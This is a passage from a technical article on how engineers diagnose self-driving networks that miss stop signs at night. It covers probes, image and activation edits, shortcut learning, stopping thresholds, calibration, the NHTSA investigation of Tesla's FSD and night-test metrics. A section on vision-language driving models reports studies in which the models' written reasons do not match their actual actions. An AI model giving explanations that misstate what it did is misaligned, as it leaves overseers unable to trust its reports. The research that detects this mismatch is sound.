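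Stop signs are at junctions, so a probe may learn to recognise junctions instead of the signs. The test should therefore include junctions without stop signs, or pairs of images that differ only in the sign. It should also use junctions absent from the probe's training data. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, held back entire drives to test their probes, because neighbouring frames from one drive are so similar that a probe can succeed by memorising the scene.

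To diagnose night failures, the engineer should train a separate probe on night images. A probe trained on daytime images may fail after dark only because the network encodes the sign differently at night.

Suppose half the test junctions have a stop sign, and a probe at 91 metres is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 58 per cent at night. The same kind of probe on the raw image is right 55 per cent of the time in both conditions. The night result is barely better than the raw-image control or guessing, which suggests a perception failure. But Theodoridis and colleagues warn that information a linear probe can't read may still be present in a more complicated form. A larger probe might find it, but a large enough probe is a new sign detector, and its success would reveal little about the original network. The good daytime result helps by showing that the linear probe can work when the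 network encodes the sign clearly.

If a probe can detect the sign at night from 91 metres and the car still doesn't stop, the policy is the most likely cause. But information in an early layer may also be lost before it reaches the layers that choose the path, so the engineer should probe several layers, including the last one before the path.

Probes can also show that a network detected an object too late. In the simulated collisions that Jeon and colleagues studied, the internal signal for the other vehicle became strong near the car only in the last second, so the policy represented the vehicle too late to avoid it.

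### Editing the sign in the image

To find out whether the sign affects the path, an engineer can change the sign in the recorded images, keep everything else the same, including the car's past speed and its route, and measure how much the planned speed changes. If the car is travelling at 45 mph and is 91 metres from the stop line, a path planned three seconds ahead won't reach the line, but it should already include braking. With a half-second delay and comfortable braking, the planned speed should fall to about 31 mph by the end of the plan.

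The direction of the change matters as well as its size. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which edits pedestrians and lighting in real driving images, points out that a drop in a benchmark score doesn't show whether a policy became more or less cautious.

Removing the sign is most informative by day, for the same reason as covering a real one on a closed road. If the network still plans to stop, it was using some other cue. At night, brightening a worn sign until it looks new is more useful. If the network now plans to stop, the dim image was a cause of the failure. If the plan doesn't change, the network either still doesn't recognise the sign or recognises it and doesn't brake. A probe on the edited images can help to tell which.

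In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from 210 real street scenes and measured how far each removal moved the path planned by Alpamayo 1, a driving model from Nvidia. Removing a red light moved the end of the path by 2.24 metres on average, compared with 0.67 metres for a green one. This suggests the model uses the colour of the light. But the measure is a distance, so it doesn't show whether the car planned to go faster without the red light.

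The evidence for stop signs is much more limited, because the scenes contained only eight. Two of them influenced the path more than any other object in their scene. The ranking of objects was also unstable. When the test was repeated with different random seeds, only about 40 per cent of the three most influential objects in each scene stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. An engineer should therefore run every edited and unedited image many times and use the average difference.

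The edit itself can also affect the result. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that image-editing models may leave part of an object behind or alter the road without anyone noticing, so two people inspected each of its edited images. In tests on roadside-camera views, *TrafficImag* (2026) found that one editing model succeeded 90 per cent of the time when removing vehicles but only 77 per cent when inserting them. Adding a stop sign is probably also harder than removing one. A useful control is to make an equally large change to something irrelevant, such as a shop sign. If that changes the planned speed just as much, the network may be reacting to the edit rather than the stop sign.

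The engineer also has to edit every frame the network uses, because a sign removed from only the latest frame is still present in the earlier ones. Panda and colleagues avoided this by giving the model a single still image and blanking its other cameras, but a car on the road uses a sequence of frames from several cameras.

### Changing the internal activity

The closest equivalent of a substitution test is to put the missing information about the sign into the network. The engineer takes the direction $w$ that a probe uses to read the sign, adds it to the layer's activity, and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

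$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A sensible value is one that raises the probe's confidence that a sign is present to its level for signs seen by day. If the network then plans to stop, its later layers can act on a sign at night, and the failure was that earlier layers didn't represent the sign. If the planned path doesn't change, the policy is a likely cause, provided that the same change produces a stop on a daytime road without a sign. Without that check, the engineer may have found a direction that the probe can read but the network doesn't use.

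Another option is to brighten the sign in a night image, run the network on it, and copy one layer's activity into the run on the original image. This doesn't rely on the probe's direction, because the two images differ only in the sign. Repeating this for each layer can show where the information gets lost.

Any large enough disturbance can change a path, so the engineer should also add random directions of the same size. These shouldn't make the car stop.

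Jeon and colleagues used the first method on predictions about other vehicles. They altered the internal prediction for one vehicle, then used a second probe to read the car's own planned path. The path changed in 36 of 59 cases for one policy, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for a third, so these predictions affect planning. But they only read the new plans with a probe and did not have the car follow them, and two of the three policies were trained on scenes without traffic lights.

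The nearest published work on stop signs is *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026). It trains a single-camera planner and then uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Some features responded to adding or removing a stop sign or changing a traffic light in the image. Strengthening individual features also changed the planned braking, steadily and in a predictable direction. To diagnose a missed stop, an engineer needs both results for the same feature, because a feature that responds to stop signs may not affect braking, and one that controls braking may respond to many things besides signs.

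Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much the features depended on the camera image. They combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two records of past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the route and past motion accounted for another 18.5 per cent. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and past motion alone. These shares depend on how different the chosen routes and motions were, but they show that much of a planner's internal activity can be unrelated to what is in front of the car.

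A probe at one place can also miss information that reaches the path by another route. Panda and colleagues measured how removing each object changed Alpamayo 1's activity at the point where its language layers pass information to its path planner. In about 17 per cent of cases, this activity hardly changed but the accuracy of the path changed noticeably. In another 17 per cent, the reverse happened. They split both measures at their medians, so unrelated measures would have disagreed in half of all cases. These disagreed in about a third, so activity at that point is a useful but rather weak guide to what the path will do.

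The methods are most convincing in combination:

| Result on a night approach | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| The probe can't read the sign in time, but adding the sign's direction produces a stop | Perception |
| The probe reads the sign in time, but brightening or removing the sign hardly changes the plan | Policy |
| The probe can't read the sign in time, and adding its direction works by day but not at night | Both |
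| The probe reads the sign only from 40 metres, and the network then plans to brake | Late perception, or too high a speed |

### What imitation can teach instead of the sign

A network that stops reliably by day may have learned a shortcut through causal confusion, as described earlier. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, called this mistake "causal misidentification". To correct it, they trained a policy that could work with many different sets of possible causes, then let it act to find out which set was right. They tested this method only in fairly simple artificial settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focused on one common false cause, the driver's previous action.

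A network can learn to predict most of a stop at a sign from the previous action alone. A comfortable stop from 45 mph takes about eight seconds, or 80 frames at ten frames a second. If a network misses the first half-second of braking and then continues any braking in the recent past, it still predicts 75 of the 80 frames correctly without using the sign. In training, the recent past comes from a human driver who braked for the sign. When the network drives by itself, nobody has started to brake, so the car continues at 45 mph unless something else, such as a slowing car ahead, causes the network to start braking.

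This also affects image edits. If the recorded driver has already begun to brake, the network may plan to stop even with the sign edited out, so the engineer should use frames from before the driver reacted.

A related mistake is the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes the usual fixes as each specific to one such problem. The general but expensive remedy is to let the network drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and train it on the answers.

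Planners can score well without camera input. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a planner could match the best published results on nuScenes using only the car's own motion as input. The test compared planned paths with recorded ones, and much of the recorded driving was simple. One such planner, AD-MLP, completed none of its Bench2Drive routes successfully when it had to drive in simulation. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive's developers attribute this to the benchmark's smaller share of straight-ahead driving.

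A driving network can likewise come to depend too heavily on other traffic. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from their simulated scenes, the policies drove off the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road should be easier. More training data reduced the effect. These scenes did not test stop signs, but if a network fails at night because the roads are quiet, we would expect removing other vehicles to make it perform worse too.

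Motzkus and Bernhard found a traffic-light shortcut in GTRS, a planner that gives each candidate path separate scores for things such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. A feature that was active when another car was close ahead also influenced the traffic-light score. They attribute this to the network having learned that a car close ahead often means a junction or a light. In a daytime queue, the planner could therefore behave correctly because of the car ahead rather than the light.

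They also switched off three other features that influenced several scores. The overall benchmark result rose from 0.496 to 0.593, mainly because the car drove more cautiously and stayed on the road. Compliance with traffic lights barely changed, from 0.9987 to 0.9989. GTRS gives full marks for traffic lights when there are none in the scene, so if it fails to detect a red light, it may give full marks to a path that runs the light.

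A network can also memorise places. Some planners, such as the one in *Driving on Memory*, use earlier drives along the same road by design, and others may learn to recognise junctions from their training images. If the network recognises a junction by its buildings, it may stop there by day and drive through when the buildings are dark. Testing it at a junction it has never seen would reveal this.

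Alternatively, the network may recognise the sign at night but have learned to stop only in daylight. This could happen if the training data contained very few stops after dark, or if the human drivers often rolled through signs on empty roads at night. An engineer can test for this by darkening a daytime image while keeping the sign legible. If a probe still detects the sign but the planned stop disappears, the fault is in the policy, and the network needs more examples of correct stops at night.

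### Results on signs and signals in simulation

Bench2Drive gives a separate score for routes that test traffic signs and signals. The table combines figures from *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The second paper adds components that score possible speeds for collisions, red lights and stop signs, and the last column gives the results with those components.

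| Network | Traffic-sign score, % | With added scoring, % |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 14 | 55 |
| VAD | 19 | 68 |
| TCP-traj | 46 | – |
| DriveMoE | 59 | – |
| Orion | 69 | – |
| SimLingo | 82 | – |
| TFv6 | 89 | 97 |

The differences are too large to generalise about how well end-to-end networks obey signs. TFv6, which did best, learned by imitating a program that follows written rules, so its examples probably contained few bad stops. The gains from the added scoring suggest that the training of UniAD and VAD put too little weight on obeying signs. But as with Schmidt and colleagues' recogniser, the gains don't show whether perception or the policy was at fault. The scores also don't separate day from night.

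Some failures are easier to classify because perception can't be at fault. *DriveZero* (2026) tested a policy that received the true colour of each traffic light. It still ran red lights in 3.88 per cent of scenes, counting only those in which the human driver had not. Adding a reward for obeying red lights cut this to 2.03 per cent, but the policy's scores fell on nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded drives, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations.

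*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that LMDrive, a driving network built on a language model, drove through a constant red light in CARLA with no other traffic present, both from a standstill and from a starting speed of 4 metres per second. Other cars could not have distracted it, but it may have failed to recognise the light. A sensible next step would be to test this with a probe or an edited image.

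General driving scores can hide such problems. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on the rules for 34 signs, using scene data instead of camera images. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of runs. Further training on good examples raised the success rate of one planner, PlanT-2, from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent. The retrained version also received the signs as a new input, so the original version's low score doesn't show that it ignored signs it had been given.

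### Models that explain their driving

Some newer driving networks are vision-language models that write a reason before they produce a path. If the log contains "slowing for the stop sign" but the car drove through, the logged reason is good evidence that some part of the network had information about a sign, although a model can also guess that a sign is there from the look of the junction. It is much weaker evidence about how the network produced the path, so it does not establish that the network saw the sign and the policy failed. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the reason and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the reason.

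Removing the image can test whether such a model uses it. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which includes 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes and tests models with clean images, corrupted images and text alone. If a model answers nearly as well from text alone, a good score with images doesn't show that it uses them.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, applied this idea to planning. They trained versions of a vision-language model on nuPlan data with different inputs and compared their scores for simulated driving three seconds ahead. The version trained with images and written reasoning scored 92.4, and the version trained with neither scored 92.5. When the researchers replaced the images with contradictory ones, the first version still scored 92.3. A version trained without the car's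 speed, past motion and route scored only 79.2. This is strong evidence that the model could reach its score without using the images. It is weaker evidence about how the model would behave at a red light, because nuPlan doesn't penalise running one.

They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned turn reversed too, but the written reason still correctly described the original turn.

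Other models do seem to use the image but not their own reasons. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons into four driving models, including instructions to brake hard, turn and accelerate. The paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the image or the car's past motion. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) judged the reasons and actions consistent overall in only 27.7 per cent of a standard model's outputs. Training for consistency reduced the mismatch but lowered path accuracy by about 5 per cent.

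*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes testing a model's written reason by removing the object it names and running the model again. If the written reason for slowing is a stop sign, an engineer can delete the sign and check whether both the sentence and the braking disappear. If the sentence disappears but the car still brakes, it was slowing for something else.

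## What the car should do when it cannot see well

Often perception and the policy are both partly at fault, as in the earlier example where perception could not clearly identify a faint roadside shape and the policy ignored it. A better camera would help, but every camera becomes unreliable at some distance or level of darkness, so the policy needs a sensible way to act on weak evidence.

### When a faint sign justifies a stop

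Let $p$ be the probability that a stop sign applies to the car, $C_{miss}$ the cost of missing a real sign and $C_{false}$ the cost of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$, and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{false}$. Stopping is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If missing a stop sign is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever $p$, the probability that a sign is present, is above 0.1. Suppose the detector gives a dim sign a probability of 0.3. Counting a needless stop as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for driving on and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for stopping. A car with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would ignore the detection and drive on, even though the expected harm is nearly four times as high.

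An engineer can also use the formula to work out how much worse a given threshold treats one error than the other. The original braking threshold of 0.1 in LAV, the research stack, fits a missed stop being nine times as bad as a needless one. The 0.9 that Feng and colleagues' tool proposed implies that the needless stop is nine times as bad, which hardly anyone would defend for a red light.

The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate. Most missed stops harm nobody because nothing is crossing, but a few are fatal, like the New Jersey crash that Lambert describes. A needless stop usually wastes a few seconds, but it can also be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deadly US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't tell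 whether those stops were needless. On a fast road with a lorry close behind, a missed stop might be only twice as harmful on average as a needless one, which would raise the threshold to 0.33. The threshold should therefore depend on the road and the traffic.

A low threshold also causes many needless stops. If a car meets 100 faint shapes that each have a 20 per cent chance of being a stop sign, a threshold of 0.1 makes it stop for all of them, and 80 of those stops are needless. If missing a sign counts as nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, this is still better than missing 20 signs (a penalty of 80 against 180), but passengers will notice the needless stops without realising that the car would otherwise have missed 20 signs.

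If the car cannot tell at 91 metres whether a shape is a stop sign, it can brake gently for a second, slowing from 45 mph to about 39, and check again from 19 metres closer. If the shape turns out to be an advertisement, the car speeds up again and has lost about a fifth of a second. Because slowing unnecessarily loses so little time, the car should start to slow at a much lower probability of a stop sign than it would need for a full stop.

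### Whether 0.3 means 0.3 in the dark

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the shapes given a probability of 0.3 are stop signs. Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, but that score is not necessarily calibrated, and one that is calibrated by day may not be at night.

To check, an engineer collects approaches on dark roads, establishes the ground truth, and takes the score for each shape at the required distance. The engineer then groups the shapes by score and counts how many in each group were real signs. The figures below are invented:

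| Average reported probability | Shapes at night | Real signs at night | Share real, night | Share real, day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 90 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 80 | 76 | 95% | 95% |

This detector is perfectly calibrated by day, but at night it underestimates the chance that a faint shape is a sign. With a threshold of 0.1, the car would ignore every shape in the first row and drive past 90 of the 362 real signs. A shape in that row has a 15 per cent chance of being a sign, which is above the threshold, so the car should stop for it.

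A common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the reported probability and the true share, weighted by the number of shapes in each group:

$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|r_k - p_k|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of shapes in group $k$, $N$ the total, $r_k$ the share that were real signs and $p_k$ the average reported probability. The error is 0 by day and 0.11 at night, but this summary doesn't show which errors affect what the car does. The gap in the first row makes the car run stop signs, while the equally large gap between 0.70 and 80 per cent never changes its behaviour. It is therefore better to look at the groups near the threshold.

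It is easy to get this check wrong in two ways. A list of detections omits signs that the detector never reported, so the engineer has to add them from the ground truth with a score of zero. Also, 50 frames from one approach to a sign are not independent results, so each approach should count once.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on images corrupted with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other faults. Calibration got worse as the corruption increased, with every method they used to estimate uncertainty, and good calibration on clean images was a poor guide to calibration on corrupted ones. Combining several separately trained networks generally held up best. The size of the effect may well differ for sign detectors on dark roads, but these results give good reason to check their calibration at night.

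Engineers can often repair calibration without retraining the detector. They fit a simple curve that converts each night-time score into the observed share of correct detections, then check it on roads not used for the fit. The curve should account for conditions, because a detector that is too confident on dewy nights and not confident enough on dry ones may look calibrated on average.

A detector can be well calibrated and still not be useful. About 36 per cent of the night-time shapes in the table are signs. A detector that gave every shape a probability of 0.36 would be perfectly calibrated, and the car would stop for all of them. When the image contains too little information to separate signs from other things, the car has to get more information or drive in a way that requires less.

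### Slowing down

A slower car needs less distance to stop, so it can wait for a better view. Solving the earlier formula for speed gives the fastest a car can go if it recognises signs at distance $d$, brakes at rate $a$ and reacts after a delay $t$:

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

With comfortable braking and a half-second delay, the results are:

| Recognition distance | Highest speed | Extra time per kilometre, compared with 45 mph |
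|---|---|---|
| 91 m | 45 mph | – |
| 60 m | 36 mph | 12 s |
| 40 m | 29 mph | 28 s |
| 25 m | 22 mph | 50 s |

The car should choose its speed using a recognition distance that covers nearly all signs, not the average. If it typically recognises signs at 60 metres but recognises one in twenty only at 40 metres, then at 36 mph it will recognise those signs too late to stop comfortably. At 29 mph it can stop comfortably for them, but a 10-kilometre trip takes nearly five minutes longer than at 45 mph, and other drivers may come up fast behind the car or overtake it badly. Slowing only near junctions causes much less delay and risk, if the car knows where they are.

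The car can partly measure its own recognition distance as it drives. If a map shows that the car has passed three stop signs, and the detector found each one only when the car was 50 metres away, that is a good reason to slow down before the next junction.

Tesla says version 15 of FSD, which was reaching early users in November 2026, should choose more appropriate speeds in bad weather (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). Nedelea gives no figures for how much the car slows or how poor the visibility has to be.

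### Using a map to expect a sign

A map lets the car estimate the odds that a sign is ahead before the camera detects it. After a camera observation, the car can update those odds by multiplying them by how many times more likely that observation is where there is a sign than where there isn't.

Suppose a faint shape is four times as likely to appear where there is a stop sign as where there is none. If the car has no map and one place in ten has a sign, the odds of a sign are 1 to 9. The shape raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. Now suppose the car has a map, and there is a sign at 98 per cent of the places where the map shows one and at one in 200 of the places where it shows none. In the dark, the detector reports nothing at 60 per cent of signs and at 95 per cent of places without one. Close up by day, it misses only one sign in 1,000.

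| Map | Camera | Probability of a sign | Action at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | Faint shape | 31% | Stop |
| Sign | Faint shape | 99.5% | Stop |
| Sign | Nothing, at night | 97% | Stop |
| Sign | Nothing, close up by day | 5% | Drive on |
| No sign | Faint shape | 2% | Drive on |

The third and fourth rows differ because failing to detect a sign in the dark is very weak evidence that no sign is there. If a policy gives that failure the same weight at night as by day, the car will disregard stop signs that are correctly marked on its map but that its camera can't see.

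The last row shows how an outdated map can be worse than no map. If a road agency put up the sign last week, the map doesn't include it yet, and the weight the car gives the map cancels out a detection that would have made it stop without a map. One remedy is to let the map raise the car's estimate that a sign is present but never lower it. The car will then stop needlessly at more faint shapes and, until the map is updated, at places where a sign has been removed. Reports from other cars that pass the same junction by day can speed up map updates, but someone has to collect and check them.

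### Asking, handing over and refusing to drive

At a steady 45 mph, a car covers the last 91 metres in 4.5 seconds, which leaves a remote assistant very little time to receive a question, look at the scene and answer. In practice, the car has to slow or stop before asking, so asking for help is at least as disruptive as a needless stop. The assistant also sees the same dark scene through the same cameras, probably as compressed video. Assistants can also make mistakes, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

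A car with a driver can hand over control, but this takes even more distance. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, the car travels 101 metres in that time and then needs another 81 to brake. The warning therefore has to come 182 metres before the line, twice the distance at which the car needed to recognise the sign. A system that waits until it has failed to find a particular sign will always warn too late, so the car has to base its warning on general visibility and give it before anything goes wrong.

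Refusing to drive at night is the simplest defence. The developer excludes darkness from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The car is then useless for much of the day in winter, and some of the people it would have carried will drive themselves home tired. A narrower exclusion, such as unlit roads with speed limits above 35 mph, keeps most of the service in a city. Either way, the car needs a plan for trips that run past sunset. Neither exclusion fixes a policy that obeys signs only when there is a car ahead, which will still fail on quiet roads by day.

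### Tesla's reduced-visibility investigation

Except for a permanent ban on night driving, these defences work best if the car can detect when its view is poor, which engineers call degradation detection. A system can look for blur, glare or low contrast in the image, check whether mapped objects appear where they should, or compare the camera with another sensor. If radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is probably wrong. A car with only cameras lacks that last check, and may have difficulty distinguishing a road that looks empty because of glare from one that is empty.

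NHTSA has been investigating this kind of failure in Tesla cars for more than two years. It names glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust, but doesn't name darkness. The case is therefore evidence about how a car detects and reports its own poor vision, but not about stop signs at night.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles and followed four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury.

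Tesla had built its degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on the crash on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

By 18 March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, and the agency had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the analysis, states that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where warnings were missing or late. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost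 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* summarizes this as "may have prevented", which is a stronger claim, because an earlier warning would have affected a crash even if the driver still couldn't avoid it. By Tesla's estimate, the update apparently would have made no difference in the other six crashes, and NHTSA's concern covers both the original system and the updated one. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

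The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The engineering analysis will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car "cannot clear", and a footnote gives darkness as an example of something headlights may clear. NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. It doesn't list night, so even a complete answer may not show how far away a Tesla can recognise a stop sign in the dark.

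In its requests, the agency asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, what confidence value triggers each alert, and whether the car slows or brakes before it hands over control. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is wrong, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss it.

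Request 16 is about the stopping rule's trade-off between false braking and missed hazards. It covers every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with counts of correct and incorrect detections and any effect on the number of real hazards missed. If Tesla raised a threshold to stop its cars braking at glare, its answer should show how many more real obstacles the cars missed as a result.

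In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects this to Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document's title is suggestive but is not evidence of its contents. Tesla has said that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates performance loss from glare, and NHTSA asks for an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

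A warning also depends on the driver being ready for it. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The letter quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In 2025 Topka, the director of the agency's defects office, had already questioned Tesla about a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". If drivers believe such statements, a handover may take longer than the estimated five seconds.

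Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for request 16 to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to find its studies on false braking. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but by early December there was no public sign that this one had, or that the agency had closed the investigation.

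## What a night test of sign and signal recognition should measure

A car can choose a safe speed at night only if its makers have tested how far away it recognises signs in the dark. To pass the test, the perception system must report the sign correctly by the required distance on every approach and keep reporting it until the car has stopped. With the braking rate and delay used earlier, the required distance is 31 metres at 25 mph, 57 at 35 mph, 91 at 45 mph and 133 at 55 mph.

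A correct report gives the sign's type, its position and the lane it applies to. The tester should look for it in the scene estimate that the policy receives, because a filter can discard a good detection before it gets there. Short gaps in the report may be harmless, so the tester should find the longest gap that doesn't change the policy's behavior, say 0.2 seconds, and count only longer gaps as failures.

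Traffic lights also change, so the car has to report each new colour quickly. Suppose a light turns yellow when a car at 45 mph is 95 metres from the line. The car can stop comfortably if it reports the change at once, but half a second later it is 85 metres away and has to brake harder.

Engineers can model the test's wording on the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the rules for systems that tell drivers the speed limit. It specifies a deadline for recognising a sign, the condition of the sign, an unobstructed view of at least one second, and the lighting, which includes night-time with dipped headlamps. Its numbers don't suit stop signs, because the deadline is two seconds after the car has passed the sign, when a car at 45 mph is 40 metres beyond it. The regulation also excludes faded or partly covered signs and weather that makes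 signs hard to see, which are some of the most likely causes of a missed stop at night.

### Why a score per image misleads

Most published results for sign detectors are scores per image. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definitions of recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are real signs. If a set of images contains 1,000 signs and the detector makes 900 reports, 800 of them correct, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 89 per cent.

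Both figures depend on how confident the detector must be before it reports a sign. Lowering that threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises the whole range of thresholds as the area under the curve of precision $P$ against recall $r$:

$$AP = \int_0^1 P(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all classes of sign. It is convenient for ranking detectors, but a car runs at one threshold, and missing a stop sign matters much more than missing an airport sign. In a benchmark with 41 equally weighted classes, a detector that never found a stop sign could still score 97.6 per cent.

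Benchmarks also count a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. At 91 metres, a standard stop sign is 17 pixels wide in the 50° camera described earlier. A box of the right size that is 6 pixels too far to one side falls below that threshold and counts as both a missed sign and a false report. That error is about 27 centimetres at the sign and would not keep the car from stopping.

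The most serious problem with mAP is that it scores each video frame separately, so it doesn't measure how long misses last. If a detector finds the sign in 60 per cent of frames and its errors are independent, it will miss the sign in all ten frames of an approach about 0.01 per cent of the time. If each error lasts for the whole approach, that rises to 40 per cent.

Timing matters as well. The three invented detectors below each find the sign in half the frames between 110 and 10 metres, on a road where the car needs to recognise it by 91 metres:

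| Detector | Recall per frame | Approaches recognised in time |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every sign, but only from 60 m | 50% | 0% |
| Finds half the signs from 110 m and never finds the rest | 50% | 50% |
| Finds every sign in every second frame from 110 m | 50% | 100%, if the software bridges one-frame gaps |

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, found that mAP responds little to late detection. They deleted the first five detections of every object from a detector's results on a set of videos. The average delay before detection, by their measure, rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames, but mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. When they instead raised the detector's confidence in objects that had been visible for at least 20 frames, mAP rose to 0.70 and the delay hardly changed. Real detectors can show the same pattern. A detector that saved computing time by analysing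 only every tenth frame in full had a higher mAP than a half-trained detector that analysed them all (0.613 against 0.567), but a slightly longer delay.

Data from Mao and colleagues also show that errors are not independent. They found many more very long delays than independent errors would produce, and attribute them to "hard instances", objects that the detector keeps missing. Dark, worn stop signs could well be among these, so an engineer shouldn't multiply error rates per frame to estimate how often the car will miss a sign.

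In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier template for safety arguments. Its examples include a claim about crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, but it doesn't show how one affects the other. They propose defining the sequences of errors that could cause a crash, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames, and measuring how often those occur. For a stop sign, the dangerous sequence is any approach without a correct, stable report by the required distance. The rate of such misses, unlike a score per image, can be used to calculate a crash rate. If a car meets ten stop signs an hour, misses one in 1,000, and crashes on one in 50 of those misses, it has one such crash every 5,000 hours on average.

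Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating organisation, addresses a similar problem in its driver-assistance protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), by scoring speed-limit displays in two ways. One score is the share of the distance driven with the correct limit displayed. The other is the share of events, mostly changes of limit, that the car handles correctly. A car that displays the correct limit along 100 kilometres of motorway but the wrong one in ten small villages scores well on distance and badly on events.

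The protocol is less useful as a guide to night driving because it combines day and night results in one score. Its route must be at least 2,000 kilometres long, with at least 10 per cent of it driven at night. A night test needs a separate score, because a car that was right all day and wrong all night could be right for 90 per cent of the protocol's route, and it needs just over 80 per cent for full points on the combined score.

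### The measures to report

These six measures cover the main ways in which recognition can fail:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Recognised in time | Share of approaches with a correct, stable report by the required distance |
| Recognition distance | The median, and the distance that 19 in 20 approaches reach (the limit of the worst twentieth) |
| Dropouts | Gaps after the first report that are longer than the policy tolerates, and the longest gap |
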